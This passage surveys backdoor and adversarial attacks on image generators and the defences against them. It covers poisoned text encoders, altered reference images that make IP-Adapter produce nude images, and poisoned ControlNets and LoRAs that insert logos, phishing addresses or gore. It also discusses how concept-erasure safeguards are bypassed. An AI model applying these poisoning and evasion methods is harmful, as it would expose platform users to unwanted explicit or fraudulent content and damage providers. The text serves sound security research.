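The usual checks suggest that a backdoored text encoder still handles ordinary prompts almost as well as a clean one. One check uses CLIP to label photographs by comparing them with the names of categories. A clean copy labels 69.8% of a standard test set correctly, and Struppek and colleagues found only a slight drop even with many backdoors installed. Another check is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Li and colleagues found that the Rickrolling attack raised the FID from 23.80 to 24.83.

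These averages hide some local damage. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) installed a Rickrolling backdoor that makes pictures black and white, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they explicitly asked for black-and-white photographs without using the trigger, the poisoned model often returned colour. The CLIP score for such prompts fell by up to 33.4%, while scores for unrelated prompts hardly changed. Their explanation is that training pulls many captions towards the target's embedding, which distorts the region around it. General test sets miss the distortion because few of their captions mention that style. If one prompt in a hundred lost a third of its score, the average would fall by only about 0.3%.

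The effect on related prompts depends on the backdoor's target. A backdoor that produced dogs caused no significant overall shift in related prompts (p = 0.83). The black-and-white backdoor moved the embeddings of related prompts 9.4 times as far from the clean encoder's as those of unrelated prompts. Comparing embeddings with the clean encoder's would be a useful test for a platform that checks uploads. Ordinary users need it less, because anyone who has the clean encoder can run that one instead.

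### Retraining the encoder against altered prompts

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, present LEAF, a method that trains CLIP's text encoder on adversarial text. It uses the teacher and student again, for the opposite purpose:

minimise over Ẽ: the sum over prompts x of max over x′ of ‖E(x) − Ẽ(x′)‖²

The inner maximization finds the most damaging version x′ of each prompt that can be made with a few character changes. The outer minimization trains the student to give x′ the same embedding that the original encoder gives the clean prompt. Because the student imitates the original encoder, it can replace it in an existing pipeline without retraining the denoiser.

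A full search for the worst x′ would be very slow. LEAF tests a fixed number of random positions in the sentence, keeps the one where a change does the most damage, and then tests random characters there. In a trial on a small encoder, this search took 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 captions. Two settings of an earlier attack took 15 and 118 seconds and produced almost the same robustness.

The researchers measured robustness by having CLIP sort news headlines into topics. When an attacker could change one character, the standard encoder got 44.7% right and the LEAF encoder 60.1%. Accuracy on clean headlines fell from 74.4% to 73.9%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.4% to 73.4%. Pairing the LEAF encoder with a similarly hardened image encoder gave 63.2% on attacked headlines. The defense requires some training, and a good deal of the vulnerability remains.

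The training reduces accuracy much more if it ignores meaning. Changing one character can turn "cat" into "car", and an encoder that learns to treat the two alike loses a distinction it needs. LEAF therefore skips changes that create a new English word. Without that rule, accuracy on photographs fell to 65.5% in one experiment, compared with 74.7% before the text training.

The team attacked Stable Diffusion XL using the same cosine objective as Zhuang and colleagues, changing only a few characters in each caption. With two characters changed, the standard model generated something completely different for two of the first five test captions. The LEAF encoders kept the images closer to the original captions at every attack strength. The study did not cover attacks that swap whole words.

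LEAF addresses only altered prompts. An attacker who supplies the encoder can supply one without LEAF, or could add a backdoor to a LEAF encoder afterwards.

### Disturbing the trigger before it reaches the encoder

If the encoder may already contain a backdoor, the defender can try to break the trigger. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) put a small program in front of the encoder that converts look-alike characters back to Latin letters, sometimes replaces words with synonyms or translations, and randomly deletes, swaps or inserts characters. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the success rate of the Rickrolling attack fell from 100% to 0% for both triggers they tried. For two backdoors in the denoiser, the success rate fell from 99% to 28% and from 100% to 30%.

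The zero is less impressive than it looks because both Rickrolling triggers were foreign characters, which the conversion step is built to remove. The team also tuned the program's settings separately for each attack, but a real defender doesn't know which attack to tune for. Struppek and colleagues had already warned that scanning for foreign characters would miss triggers made of emojis or acronyms.

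The original paper described the loss of image quality as minimal, and in the Rickrolling test FID improved from 41.36 to 31.25. Several of the same researchers later reported worse results in *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which tested the 2024 program against EvilEdit, a backdoor in the denoiser. FID was 85.11, and the backdoor still succeeded in 32% or 63% of attempts, depending on the judge. The researchers blame the random edits for changing the meaning of prompts, for example by turning "cat" into "car".

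PEPPER replaces the random edits with a language model, which rewrites the prompt in words that are far from the original in meaning but should produce a similar picture. "Latte" might become "beige beverage". The distance matters because phrases close to a backdoor's trigger can also activate it. In the EvilEdit test, the attack still succeeded 99% or 100% of the time after synonym substitution or ordinary paraphrasing. PEPPER cut the success rate to 1% or less, with an FID of 37.95. Against Rickrolling, the success rate was 0% with GPT-4.1 as the rewriter and at most 1% with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

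Both methods work without access to the encoder's weights, and both leave the backdoor in place. The user gives up some control over the wording, and PEPPER adds a call to a language model for every prompt. That model becomes another guidance module, placed where a malicious prompt tool could insert a trigger. Random edits might also break adversarial strings like those Zhuang and colleagues found, but neither paper tested this. The PEPPER paper leaves adaptive attacks, such as backdoors built to survive long prompts, to future work.

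### T5 and large language models as encoders

Nearly all of these numbers come from generators that use CLIP alone. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders: two versions of CLIP (CLIP-L and CLIP-G) and the much larger language model T5-XXL. *Tuning Just Enough* applied the Rickrolling loss to each encoder separately and tested every combination. The table gives the smallest set of encoders that an attacker can alter and get about the same result as altering all three. The last column shows the result when the attacker trains only small LoRA add-ons for those encoders.

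| What the trigger changes | Encoders altered | Success, full training | Success, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt | CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5 | 97.8% | 99% |
| One object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% |
| The style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% |
| An action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% |

T5 makes it harder to replace the whole prompt. Altering only the two CLIP encoders did so about 70% of the time. But the object attack required altering only CLIP-G. The denoiser drew the attacker's object even though the other two encoders still encoded "dog" correctly. The LoRA add-ons contained at most 0.2% of the encoders' combined parameters, which removes most of the extra work of attacking a large encoder.

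T5 can be attacked in the same way. *Tuning Just Enough* reports that Li and colleagues made FLUX.1 generate cats instead of dogs by attacking only one of its two text encoders, such as T5.

Altered prompts may transfer less well to FLUX. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that adversarial-prompt methods designed for CLIP are much less effective on FLUX, because T5's embeddings reflect the meaning of the sentence more than its individual words. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tested FLUX-1.1-Pro with ordinary disturbances to the prompt, and the average CLIP score (multiplied by 100) fell from 32.05 to 32.00. The paper's robustness measure was 94.73%, which suggests that the scores of individual images rose or fell by about 5% and that these changes cancelled out. Neither result is strong evidence of how well T5 would resist an attacker who optimises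 against it directly. Random characters barely affected Stable Diffusion 1.4 either.

No published work appears to test either route on generators that encode prompts with a large language model, such as FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2.1. *Tuning Just Enough* mentions HiDream-I1, which has a Llama model among its four encoders, but does not attack it. The backdoor loss needs only an encoder that turns text into vectors, so these generators are probably vulnerable to a poisoned encoder. It is harder to guess whether a handful of characters could mislead them. Among the defences, LEAF has been developed only for CLIP encoders, and the PEPPER experiments used only Stable Diffusion.

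## How can an altered reference image change what is generated?

Most published adversarial prompts contain non-words or sexual terms, so few people would copy one into a generator by accident. An altered reference image is much harder to notice, because an attacker can spread the alteration over hundreds of thousands of pixels. *Mind the Trojan Horse* tests this kind of attack on IP-Adapter, an add-on that feeds a photograph or painting to the denoiser alongside the text.

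### Matching an unsafe image inside the encoder

In principle, the attacker wants the small alteration that is most likely to make the whole service produce an unsafe picture. Searching for it directly would require a copy of the denoiser and a gradient through the sampling loop. The design of IP-Adapter makes this unnecessary, because the reference image x reaches the rest of the system only through a frozen image encoder f:

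generated image = G(noise, prompt, f(x))

Here G stands for everything after the encoder. As with text embeddings, G treats two reference images nearly alike if their features nearly match. The attacker therefore chooses a harmless image x_b and an unsafe image x_u, and looks for an altered image x′ that solves

minimise over x′: distance(f(x′), f(x_u)), subject to ‖x′ − x_b‖ ≤ ε

The constraint keeps each pixel within a small distance ε of the harmless original, so a person still sees an ordinary painting. The objective moves the painting's features towards those of the unsafe image. The formula doesn't involve the denoiser, the adapter's own weights or the user's prompt, so the attacker needs only the encoder.

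The encoder that processes the reference image is usually public. IP-Adapter uses CLIP's image encoder, and Ye and colleagues designed the adapter to work with other models fine-tuned from the same base. In *Mind the Trojan Horse*, three of the five text-to-image systems and the virtual try-on system use the same version of CLIP. An attacker can therefore prepare the altered image on their own computer, without querying the service.

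An altered image can work even if its features only partly match those of the unsafe image. The simplest adapters pass on one vector for the whole image, and for one of these the cosine similarity between the altered and unsafe images reached 0.90. More detailed adapters pass on a grid of features from the encoder's second-last layer. Their similarity was only about 0.65, but this was still enough to produce unsafe pictures most of the time.

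### An innocent user submits the image

The paper calls this a "hijacking attack" because the attacker relies on another user to submit the altered image. The attacker might upload an altered copy of a popular painting. A user who wants a picture in that style then downloads the copy and submits it to an image-generation service with an innocent prompt, and the service returns a nude figure.

The attacker aims to damage the provider's reputation. The user sees nothing wrong with the painting or the prompt, and may conclude that the service is biased towards sexual content. Blocking the finished image only partly helps, because the user learns from the refusal that the service made something unsafe from a harmless request.

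The researchers tested the technical steps but assumed the social ones, such as people finding the altered copy among many clean ones. To show that complaints can hurt a provider, they cite a case that didn't involve an attack. In February 2024, Google stopped its generator from making pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate images.

### Results on twelve systems

The team tested twelve combinations of generator and adapter, all built on the older models Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Kolors. Five generated images from text, six did inpainting (filling in part of an existing picture), and one was a virtual try-on system. For the text-to-image task, the team altered 20 paintings and paired each with 50 prompts, giving 1,000 images per setting.

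Users can set a weight that multiplies the adapter's contribution. The table shows the share of images that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged as NSFW under the stronger of two versions of the attack.

| Generator and adapter | Harmless painting, weight 1.0 | Altered painting, weight 0.25 | Altered painting, weight 0.5 | Altered painting, weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, single vector | 4.5% | 21.7% | 86.5% | 95.3% |
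| Stable Diffusion 1.5, grid | 7.0% | 6.6% | 69.8% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, single vector | 4.7% | 1.6% | 41.8% | 85.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, grid | 3.6% | 1.1% | 49.6% | 95.8% |
| Kolors, grid | 3.6% | 1.1% | 46.6% | 77.0% |

NudeNet gave lower rates of 54.1% to 81.4% at full weight. Both detectors make mistakes, but the harmless paintings went through the same detectors, so false alarms can't explain the difference. Even when limited to a quarter of the usual pixel change, the attack produced NSFW rates of 20.7% to 55.5% at full weight.

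The stronger version measures distance by the angle between feature vectors, and the weaker one by their squared difference. The choice mattered most on Kolors, where the weaker version reached only 31.6%. The researchers found that the angle between grid features tracked the visual similarity of images more closely than the squared difference, so a small angle is a better sign that the generator will produce a similar image.

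The virtual try-on system puts a garment from a photograph onto a picture of a person. Altering the garment photographs raised the NSFW rate from 5.4% to 83.3%. The attack worked even though the attacker could not access the separate module that captures the fabric's texture. It also worked on the system's public online demo.

In the inpainting task, a user replaces the face in a portrait with one from the web, and the attacker alters the web image to try to make the model insert a different face. A face recogniser scored the likeness between the generated face and the attacker's target. When the target was an ordinary human face, the attack raised the score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.05 to 0.41, compared with 0.48 when the target face was submitted openly. Some adapters combine CLIP with a face recogniser, and success then depends on which one the attacker fools. On one such adapter,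 fooling the face recogniser raised the score to 0.35, while fooling CLIP left it at 0.07. Combining the two encoders gives little lasting protection, since an attacker can optimise against both at once.

### Why faithful adapters are more exposed

The attack makes the generator behave roughly as if the user had submitted the unsafe image, so it can't achieve much more than that image would. At an adapter weight of 0.25, the unsafe image itself produced an NSFW rate of only 22.0% on the most affected system, almost the same as the altered painting's 21.7%. The rates at that weight are therefore low because the adapter has little influence, even though the attack on the encoder works just as well.

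Other tools for image prompts follow the same pattern. Stable Diffusion Image Variations closely imitates its reference image, and the attack reached 98.3%, against 99.6% for the unsafe image. T2I-Adapter's style module imitates poorly, and the attack reached only 10.6%, against 12.0% for the unsafe image. The attack still lowered the outputs' CLIP similarity to the harmless painting from 0.74 to about 0.52, which shows that the wrong features had reached the generator even though it reproduced them poorly.

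Providers can reduce the risk by turning the weight down, but this makes the product worse because customers want an adapter that follows the reference image closely. A user who is unhappy with a weak resemblance may also turn the weight up, strengthening the attack without knowing it.

### Filters and concept erasure

An input filter could compare the reference image's features with the CLIP embedding of a word such as "nudity". On the simplest Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapter, the average similarity was 0.169 for harmless paintings and 0.296 for altered ones, a wide enough gap to set a threshold. On the equivalent Stable Diffusion XL adapter, the averages were closer, at 0.340 and 0.391. The researchers did not test this filter against an attacker trying to evade it. The filter also needs a list of forbidden concepts, and an image altered to insert a particular person's face may not match any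 of them.

Output filters have the errors described earlier, and a user whose request they block still gets no picture.

Concept erasure aims to make a generator unable to produce forbidden content. One method, ESD-u, fine-tunes parts of the denoiser to remove the concept of nudity, and is meant to work whatever the prompt. In the researchers' tests, a text attack on ESD-u succeeded 39.8% of the time, as judged by the NSFW checker. When they added an IP-Adapter, an altered painting used as the reference image succeeded nearly 80% of the time. The adapter therefore provides a way around the safeguard, which ESD-u's developers had tested only with text.

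Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the sampling loop away from unsafe concepts, produced fewer unsafe images at its strongest settings. But it did so partly by ignoring the reference image, so users with clean paintings also got poorer results. The researchers also tried SafeGen, which changes the denoiser so that it blurs nudity, and SAFREE, which adjusts how the denoiser uses the prompt during generation.

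The next table compares both with FARE, a method for hardening the encoder. All rows use an adapter weight of 1.0. The last two columns give the CLIP similarity between the output and the harmless painting, first with the clean file and then with the altered one.

| Defence and system | NSFW rate under attack | Similarity, clean file | Similarity, altered file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen, Stable Diffusion 1.4, single vector | 95.7% | 0.83 | 0.52 |
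| SAFREE, Stable Diffusion XL, single vector | 63.8% | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| FARE, Stable Diffusion 1.5, grid | 33.8% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| FARE, Stable Diffusion XL, grid | 26.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The systems differ, so the rows are not a strict ranking. SafeGen lowered the nudity rate to 16.6%, partly because NudeNet misses blurred bodies that a person can still recognise.

The last column shows that filters and erasure may remove the nudity but can't restore the painting. With SafeGen or SAFREE, even a safe output bears little resemblance to the painting, because the denoiser has only the features of a different image to work from. A defence can give the user the intended result only if it corrects those features, either by changing the encoder or by cleaning the image before encoding.

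### Repairing the features

FARE trains CLIP's image encoder in much the same way that LEAF, from some of the same researchers, trains its text encoder. It, too, teaches a copy of the encoder to ignore alterations, in this case small changes δ to the pixels:

minimise over f̃: the sum over images x of max over small δ of ‖f(x) − f̃(x + δ)‖²

As with LEAF, a provider can put the new encoder f̃ into an existing system without retraining the denoiser.

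FARE worked best in virtual try-on, where it cut the NSFW rate from 83.3% to 7.8%. Outputs for altered garments had a CLIP similarity of at least 0.94 to those the system normally makes from clean garments. In the text-to-image task, the rate on the Stable Diffusion XL grid adapter fell from 95.8% to 26.9%, even though FARE's training covers only the encoder's overall image vector and the grid adapter uses features from an earlier layer.

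But more than a quarter of the images were still flagged. Some of these were false alarms or accidents, since clean paintings also had higher NSFW rates with FARE than without it (12.5% instead of 7.0% on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 grid adapter). FARE also makes the adapter less accurate, because the new encoder's features don't quite match those the adapter learned from. The loss was largest for faces. In inpainting with clean photographs, the face-recognition score between the output and the user's chosen face fell from 0.41 to 0.29 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.35 to 0.19 on Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers suspect this is because the training images include few faces. Retraining the adapter with the hardened encoder might help, though they did not try it. There is also little reason to expect FARE to resist kinds of alteration that its training left out.

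It is difficult to remove the alteration by cleaning the reference image first. DiffPure tries to do this by adding noise to the image and then removing the noise with a diffusion model. It seemed to work as well as FARE until the researchers adapted the attack to account for DiffPure's randomness, after which FARE was clearly better. They left out JPEG compression as a defence because they expected it to give a false sense of security.

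A provider could also keep its encoder secret. The researchers simulated this by preparing images with one CLIP encoder and using them against systems with another. The NSFW rate was at most 29.3%, even with larger alterations than in the main tests, but it rose to 73.6% when they prepared the images with a FARE-trained encoder. So secrecy offers only partial protection, and publishing a hardened encoder like this one can help attackers against systems that haven't adopted it.

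### Attacks that need the whole model

Wang, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model*, attacked services in which the provider fixes the prompt, such as an app that only recolours clothes. They describe their method as the first to control the output through the image alone, but the IP-Adapter study came earlier. Their method compares the finished picture with a target:

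minimise over x: ‖(output(x, prompt) − target) ⊙ mask‖²

The mask lets the attacker alter one part of a picture and leave the rest alone. This gives finer control than matching features but requires access to the complete generator. The objective also has no explicit limit on how much the input image may change.

The attack was tested on four older inpainting models, two versions each of Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky. On average, two detectors judged 37% to 64% of the generated images sexual or disturbing. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack worked almost as well with prompts the attacker had not prepared for. Its success on other models varied: altered images made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 succeeded 45% of the time on version 2.0, but those made for Kandinsky 2.2 succeeded only 11% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. An attacker who doesn't know which generator the victim will use is therefore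 better off attacking an encoder that many generators share.

### Current image editors

Newer editing models such as Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit no longer need a separate adapter. They take in the reference image by two routes:

edited image = G(noise, V(x), F(x, instruction))

V compresses the image while preserving its appearance. F is a vision-language model that processes the image together with the user's instruction, and its output specifies what the denoiser should change. Like the CLIP encoder in IP-Adapter, F is a public pretrained network.

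The best evidence that an altered image can mislead F comes from people trying to protect photographs. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NullEdit*, altered portraits so that strangers could not edit them. For an instruction p, their method minimises

Sim(F(x′, p), F(x, p)) − Sim(F(x′, p), F(x, "no edit"))

where Sim is cosine similarity. The first term moves the altered photograph away from the features that would normally trigger the edit, and the second moves it towards those of a request to change nothing. Both terms are necessary. With only the first, the editor produced badly corrupted pictures. With only the second, most edits went ahead, because the two sets of features are similar to begin with.

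On a set of celebrity portraits, an automatic score of how well the output followed the editing instruction fell from 0.592 to −1.218 on Step1X-Edit and from 0.964 to −0.897 on Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. The person generally remained recognisable. Changing what reaches the denoiser through F could therefore cancel an edit while the picture still looked natural.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DiE-VL*, went further by computing the alteration using only the public vision-language model, without the weights of either editor's denoiser. They tested the same altered files on both editors, with instructions not used in the optimisation. Compared with the best earlier protection, the editors' compliance with instructions fell by a further 80.7% on Step1X-Edit and 71.6% on Qwen-Image-Edit. The files still worked after JPEG compression and resizing, whereas the IP-Adapter study mostly assumed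 lossless images. The method assumes that the editors share the vision-language model used to prepare the files.

*DeContext as Defense* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2025) describes another protective method, which works on FLUX.1 Kontext. The method weakened the attention layers' link to the reference image, so the edited picture no longer showed the same person.

These results make it likely that the weakness in IP-Adapter persists in current editors, but the success rates of attacks on IP-Adapter may not carry over. Stopping an edit is easier than producing a chosen unsafe image, and the route through V still supplies the photograph's true appearance. None of the three protective studies tried to replace the content with content chosen by an attacker.

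Commercial editors with secret components can be misled by a cruder method that needs no access to any encoder. Sun and colleagues hid a car logo in pictures by making it too faint for most people to notice. The logo appeared in 45% of Gemini's edits when the background was plain, but in only 1% when it was textured. The researchers also poisoned an image generator so that it drew such faint patterns into its pictures, which a victim would later take to an uncompromised editor. Across six patterns and two commercial editors, the pattern appeared in the edited picture 48.13% of the time on average. A check of the editor would find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in the generator.

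The person submitting the image may also be the attacker. Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026, *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*) and Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026, *When the Editing Intent Is Split*) found that commercial editors often carry out harmful requests expressed partly or wholly through images. Refusal is a suitable defence here because the user's request is itself harmful. Both teams propose working out the complete edit from all the inputs before judging whether it is safe.

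Hou and colleagues had the vision-language model already inside Qwen-Image-Edit assess each request in words. The share of harmful requests that went through fell from 100% to 66.9%. In a separate test that mixed harmful and harmless requests, the method caught 75% of the harmful ones, but only about half when the model had to answer without reasoning first. It was weaker against fabricated or misleading content, which a model often can't recognise without up-to-date knowledge of the world.

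## What can a downloaded ControlNet or LoRA hide?

A downloaded add-on stays in the pipeline for every request, whereas an altered reference image affects only the requests that include it. Hugging Face hosts more than 1,100 ControlNets, according to *Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025), and anyone can upload another with little or no checking. LoRAs are far more numerous. Chen and colleagues cite a figure of 868,069 trained on Civitai in a single month.

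### How a poisoned ControlNet overrides the prompt

A ControlNet leaves the denoiser frozen and adds a correction, called a residual, to what the denoiser computes. Lapid and Dubin write the combined noise prediction as a sum:

ε̂(xₜ, c) = ε_frozen(xₜ) + r(xₜ, c)

Here c is the layout image, such as an edge map, and r is the residual. Both terms also depend on the prompt, which is omitted for brevity. The real network adds the residual between layers, not at the output, but the sum is close enough to show the problem.

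Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_frozen − r‖², where ε is the true noise. The frozen part can't change, so the best residual is whatever the frozen part leaves out:

r(xₜ, c) = (average true noise, given xₜ and c) − ε_frozen(xₜ)

With clean training data, the residual mostly adds information about the layout. To poison the data, the attacker puts a small mark on some of the training photographs and recomputes their edge maps so that each map includes the mark's outline. The attacker then replaces those photographs with an NSFW picture. The training method stays the same, but for a marked map the correct prediction is now the noise added to the NSFW picture. The residual therefore has to supply the whole difference between that picture and the one the frozen denoiser would have drawn from the prompt. The loss doesn't limit the residual's size or restrict it to layout. The rest of the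 marked map still describes the original photograph, which no longer matches the training image, so the ControlNet also learns to ignore the layout when the mark is present.

Lapid and Dubin tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2, both older models. They took 1,000 training images and 100 test images from each of two datasets, ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) and CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces). The mark was their company's logo. They counted an output as a success only if an NSFW detector gave it a probability above 0.7 and its CLIP embedding was close to that of the attacker's picture.

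| Share of training images poisoned | ImageNet, version 1.5 | ImageNet, version 2 | CelebA-HQ, version 1.5 | CelebA-HQ, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 90% | 64% | 98% |
| 5% | 100% | 98% | 96% | 74% |
| 10% | 89% | 100% | 96% | 92% |

At 1%, ten poisoned images were enough for a success rate of 90% or more in three of the four cases. More poison did not always help, and on faces with version 2, success fell from 98% at 1% to 74% at 5%. With 100 test images, the margin of error on the 74% is about nine percentage points, so the small test set can't explain the whole drop. The paper gives one figure per setting, and chance differences between training runs may account for some of the rest.

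The low poison rates matter mainly for an attacker who adds poisoned images to a dataset that someone else will train on, because an attacker who trains and publishes the ControlNet can poison as much of the data as they like.

A user could trigger the backdoor by accident, because edge detection preserved the logo even when it was almost invisible in the photograph. A user who looked at the edge map might notice the logo, however. In three of the four cases, the attack reached full effect at roughly the strength where the logo becomes visible.

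The evidence that poisoned ControlNets behave normally on clean inputs is weaker. Lapid and Dubin conclude that clean layouts produce images indistinguishable from those of an unpoisoned ControlNet, but their table of image-quality measurements includes no unpoisoned ControlNet. On faces with version 2, the CLIP similarity for clean inputs fell from 0.69 at 1% poison to 0.61 at 10%. The prompts were also short templates that name a category, so it is unclear how well the hidden picture would override a long, detailed prompt.

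### Why the effect appears suddenly

Users can set a conditioning scale s, which multiplies the residual:

ε̂ = ε_frozen + s · r

Lapid and Dubin varied s for the ControlNets trained with 5% poison and measured the average NSFW score of the outputs. When s was below 0.4, the score was close to zero in all four cases. Above s = 0.5, the score rose steeply in three cases and levelled off at its maximum by about s = 0.7. In the fourth case, faces with version 2, it rose more slowly and levelled off at a score near 0.65. The number of denoising steps made little difference.

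The rise is probably sudden because each sampling step starts from the result of the previous one. If the residual is weak, the frozen denoiser keeps pulling the image back towards the prompt. Once the residual is strong enough to settle the composition, the denoiser is working from a half-formed NSFW image, and its later steps help complete it.

As with IP-Adapter, lowering the scale would suppress the attack but also weaken control. Lapid and Dubin tested no defences, but they call for checks on where layout data come from, detectors designed for layout images, and training methods with provable guarantees.

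### What researchers have hidden in LoRAs

A LoRA has much less capacity than a ControlNet, and training one on poisoned data often fails to implant a backdoor. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a LoRA that draws cars as usual but draws a cat when the prompt puts a particular everyday adjective before "car". Ordinary training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples succeeded only about 5% of the time. The two prompts have similar embeddings but require completely different pictures, and a low-rank correction can't easily separate them.

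Their method, MasqLoRA, solves this by training a LoRA for the text encoder as well as one for the denoiser. It adds a loss that moves the embedding of the trigger:

(1 − s_target)² + (1 + s_ordinary)²

Here s_target is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the trigger and "cat", and s_ordinary is the similarity between the embeddings of the trigger and "car". The loss is smallest when s_target is 1 and s_ordinary is −1. The trigger becomes a synonym for "cat", which the denoiser can already draw. MasqLoRA also gives extra weight to the noisiest steps when it trains on poisoned examples, because those steps determine the image's composition.

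The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on Stable Diffusion XL, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5,000 triggered images for each of three target objects. On version 1.5, the CLIP score (multiplied by 100) for ordinary prompts was 31.42, compared with 32.36 for a clean LoRA. The attack also hid six kinds of disturbing content, including nudity and gore, in LoRAs for artistic styles, with success rates between 75% and 88%. The attacker has to limit the weight on the extra loss, because when it was too high, plain requests for a car also began to produce cats.

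PoisonLoRA, Chen and colleagues' attack, imitates a popular LoRA and adds hidden behavior. Some of the imitations target ordinary users. For example, a prompt that mentions sports clothing produces clothing with a particular brand's logo, or another common word makes a phishing site's address appear in the picture. Other imitations produce sexual or gory images, but only for users who know a secret code. These users are willing participants, and the aim is to distribute such content through a platform that bans it.

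An attacker can hide a logo or an address in a LoRA by training a new LoRA to match the original's noise predictions on ordinary prompts while it also learns from altered pictures. In the experiments, this took fewer than 20 examples. An attacker can also install a secret code without any images, by editing the cross-attention weights so that the code has the same effect as a forbidden word. This edit took 17 seconds, compared with almost five minutes to train an ordinary LoRA.

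In tests of 500 images per setting, the logos and addresses appeared 86% to 98% of the time, and the secret codes worked 85% to 100% of the time. For comparison, the base model alone drew the brand's logo in 13.8% of images when the prompt contained the same clothing word. People who compared images from the original and poisoned LoRAs preferred the poisoned version in 40% to 60% of cases, counting ties as half, so the two were about equally attractive.

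### Merging and changing the base model

Chen and colleagues designed PoisonLoRA to keep working when downloaders switch to a different base model, change its strength or merge it with other LoRAs. A LoRA with correction ΔW and strength α produces the weights W₀ + αΔW. Suppose the user switches to a base model whose weights differ by D and changes the strength by d. The new weights are

(W₀ + D) + (α + d)ΔW = W₀ + α[ΔW + (D + dΔW)/α]

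The right-hand side is the original base model with a slightly disturbed LoRA. An attacker who doesn't know what users will do can therefore train the LoRA to keep working under any small disturbance δ:

minimise over ΔW: max over small δ of loss(W₀ + α(ΔW + δ))

Merging in a second LoRA also adds a matrix to the weights, so the same argument applies as long as the total change is small.

The researchers trained their LoRAs on DreamShaper, a popular community version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The logo and phishing attacks still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time with three other base models from Civitai, and 83% to 100% of the time with four from Liblib. But these models are closely related. A LoRA's matrices must match the dimensions of the base model, so a LoRA made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 will not work in a different architecture such as FLUX.

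The table shows attack success rates after merging one poisoned LoRA with one clean one. The attack was weaker when the clean LoRA had more influence. The phishing attack worked better when the prompt also contained the word that activates the poisoned LoRA's advertised style, as a normal user's prompt would.

| Weight of poisoned to clean LoRA | Phishing address, with style word | Phishing address, without style word | Sexual content, secret code |
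|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0.66 | 98.6% | 82.8% | 88.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 97.6% | 76.0% | 80.4% |
| 1 : 1.5 | 75.2% | 29.4% | 46.4% |

The merged LoRAs also produced sexual images in 4% to 10% of cases without the code. Chen and colleagues suggest that this might not alarm a casual user, but unrequested nudity in even one picture out of 25 would probably attract complaints.

They also merged a poisoned LoRA with clean ones several times in a row on Civitai, to imitate a chain of remixes. The logo and phishing attacks still worked in every test image after the fifth round. This probably depends on how people combine the files. If each merge averaged two LoRAs, the poisoned one would lose half its strength every time, and one LoRA with hidden gore succeeded 98% of the time at full strength but only 8% at half strength. They therefore probably added the LoRAs at close to full strength, and remixers who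 average them may remove much of the effect without knowing it.

Lyu and colleagues loaded several backdoored LoRAs at once. With four object LoRAs, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 91.6%. With four style LoRAs, it fell from 81.4% to 65.5%, and the CLIP score for ordinary prompts dropped from 30.6 to 23.4, a loss of quality that users might notice. They report no tests with a different base model.

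### How the platforms responded

The poisoned LoRAs that Chen and colleagues uploaded to Civitai and Liblib escaped detection and worked in both sites' online generators. The sites use file hashes to find reposted copies, but a retrained imitation has a different hash from the original, and its publisher can choose harmless preview images. The researchers kept the uploads private, deleted them straight after the experiments and did not upload any LoRAs with sexual or gory content. Their test therefore doesn't show whether later scans or user reports would have caught a public upload. They contacted both platforms twice, and both acknowledged the findings, but neither gave a detailed plan to address the problem.

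A separate trial suggests that such a LoRA could attract users. The researchers published harmless imitations of popular LoRAs, which were downloaded more than 100 times within 24 hours.

### Do detectors for backdoored main models work on add-ons?

Most backdoor detectors examine the complete generator while it processes a prompt. Loading a LoRA only changes the generator's weights, so these detectors can run without modification. Detection depends more on how the backdoor changes the picture than on which file it came from.

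T2IShield, an early detector by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, uses cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. With a normal prompt, "dog" and "grass" have different maps. With a trigger that takes over the whole picture, the maps of all the words become similar. T2IShield measures the average distance between each map Mᵢ and the mean map M̄,

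F = average over words of ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

and flags the prompt if F is below a threshold. A more refined version compares the covariance of the maps. To find the trigger, T2IShield splits the prompt in half, checks which half still produces the same picture, and repeats. Its F1 score for detection, which combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 88.9%. One of the two attacks in its tests, VillanDiffusion, puts the backdoor in a LoRA, so there is direct evidence that this kind of detector can work on an add-on.

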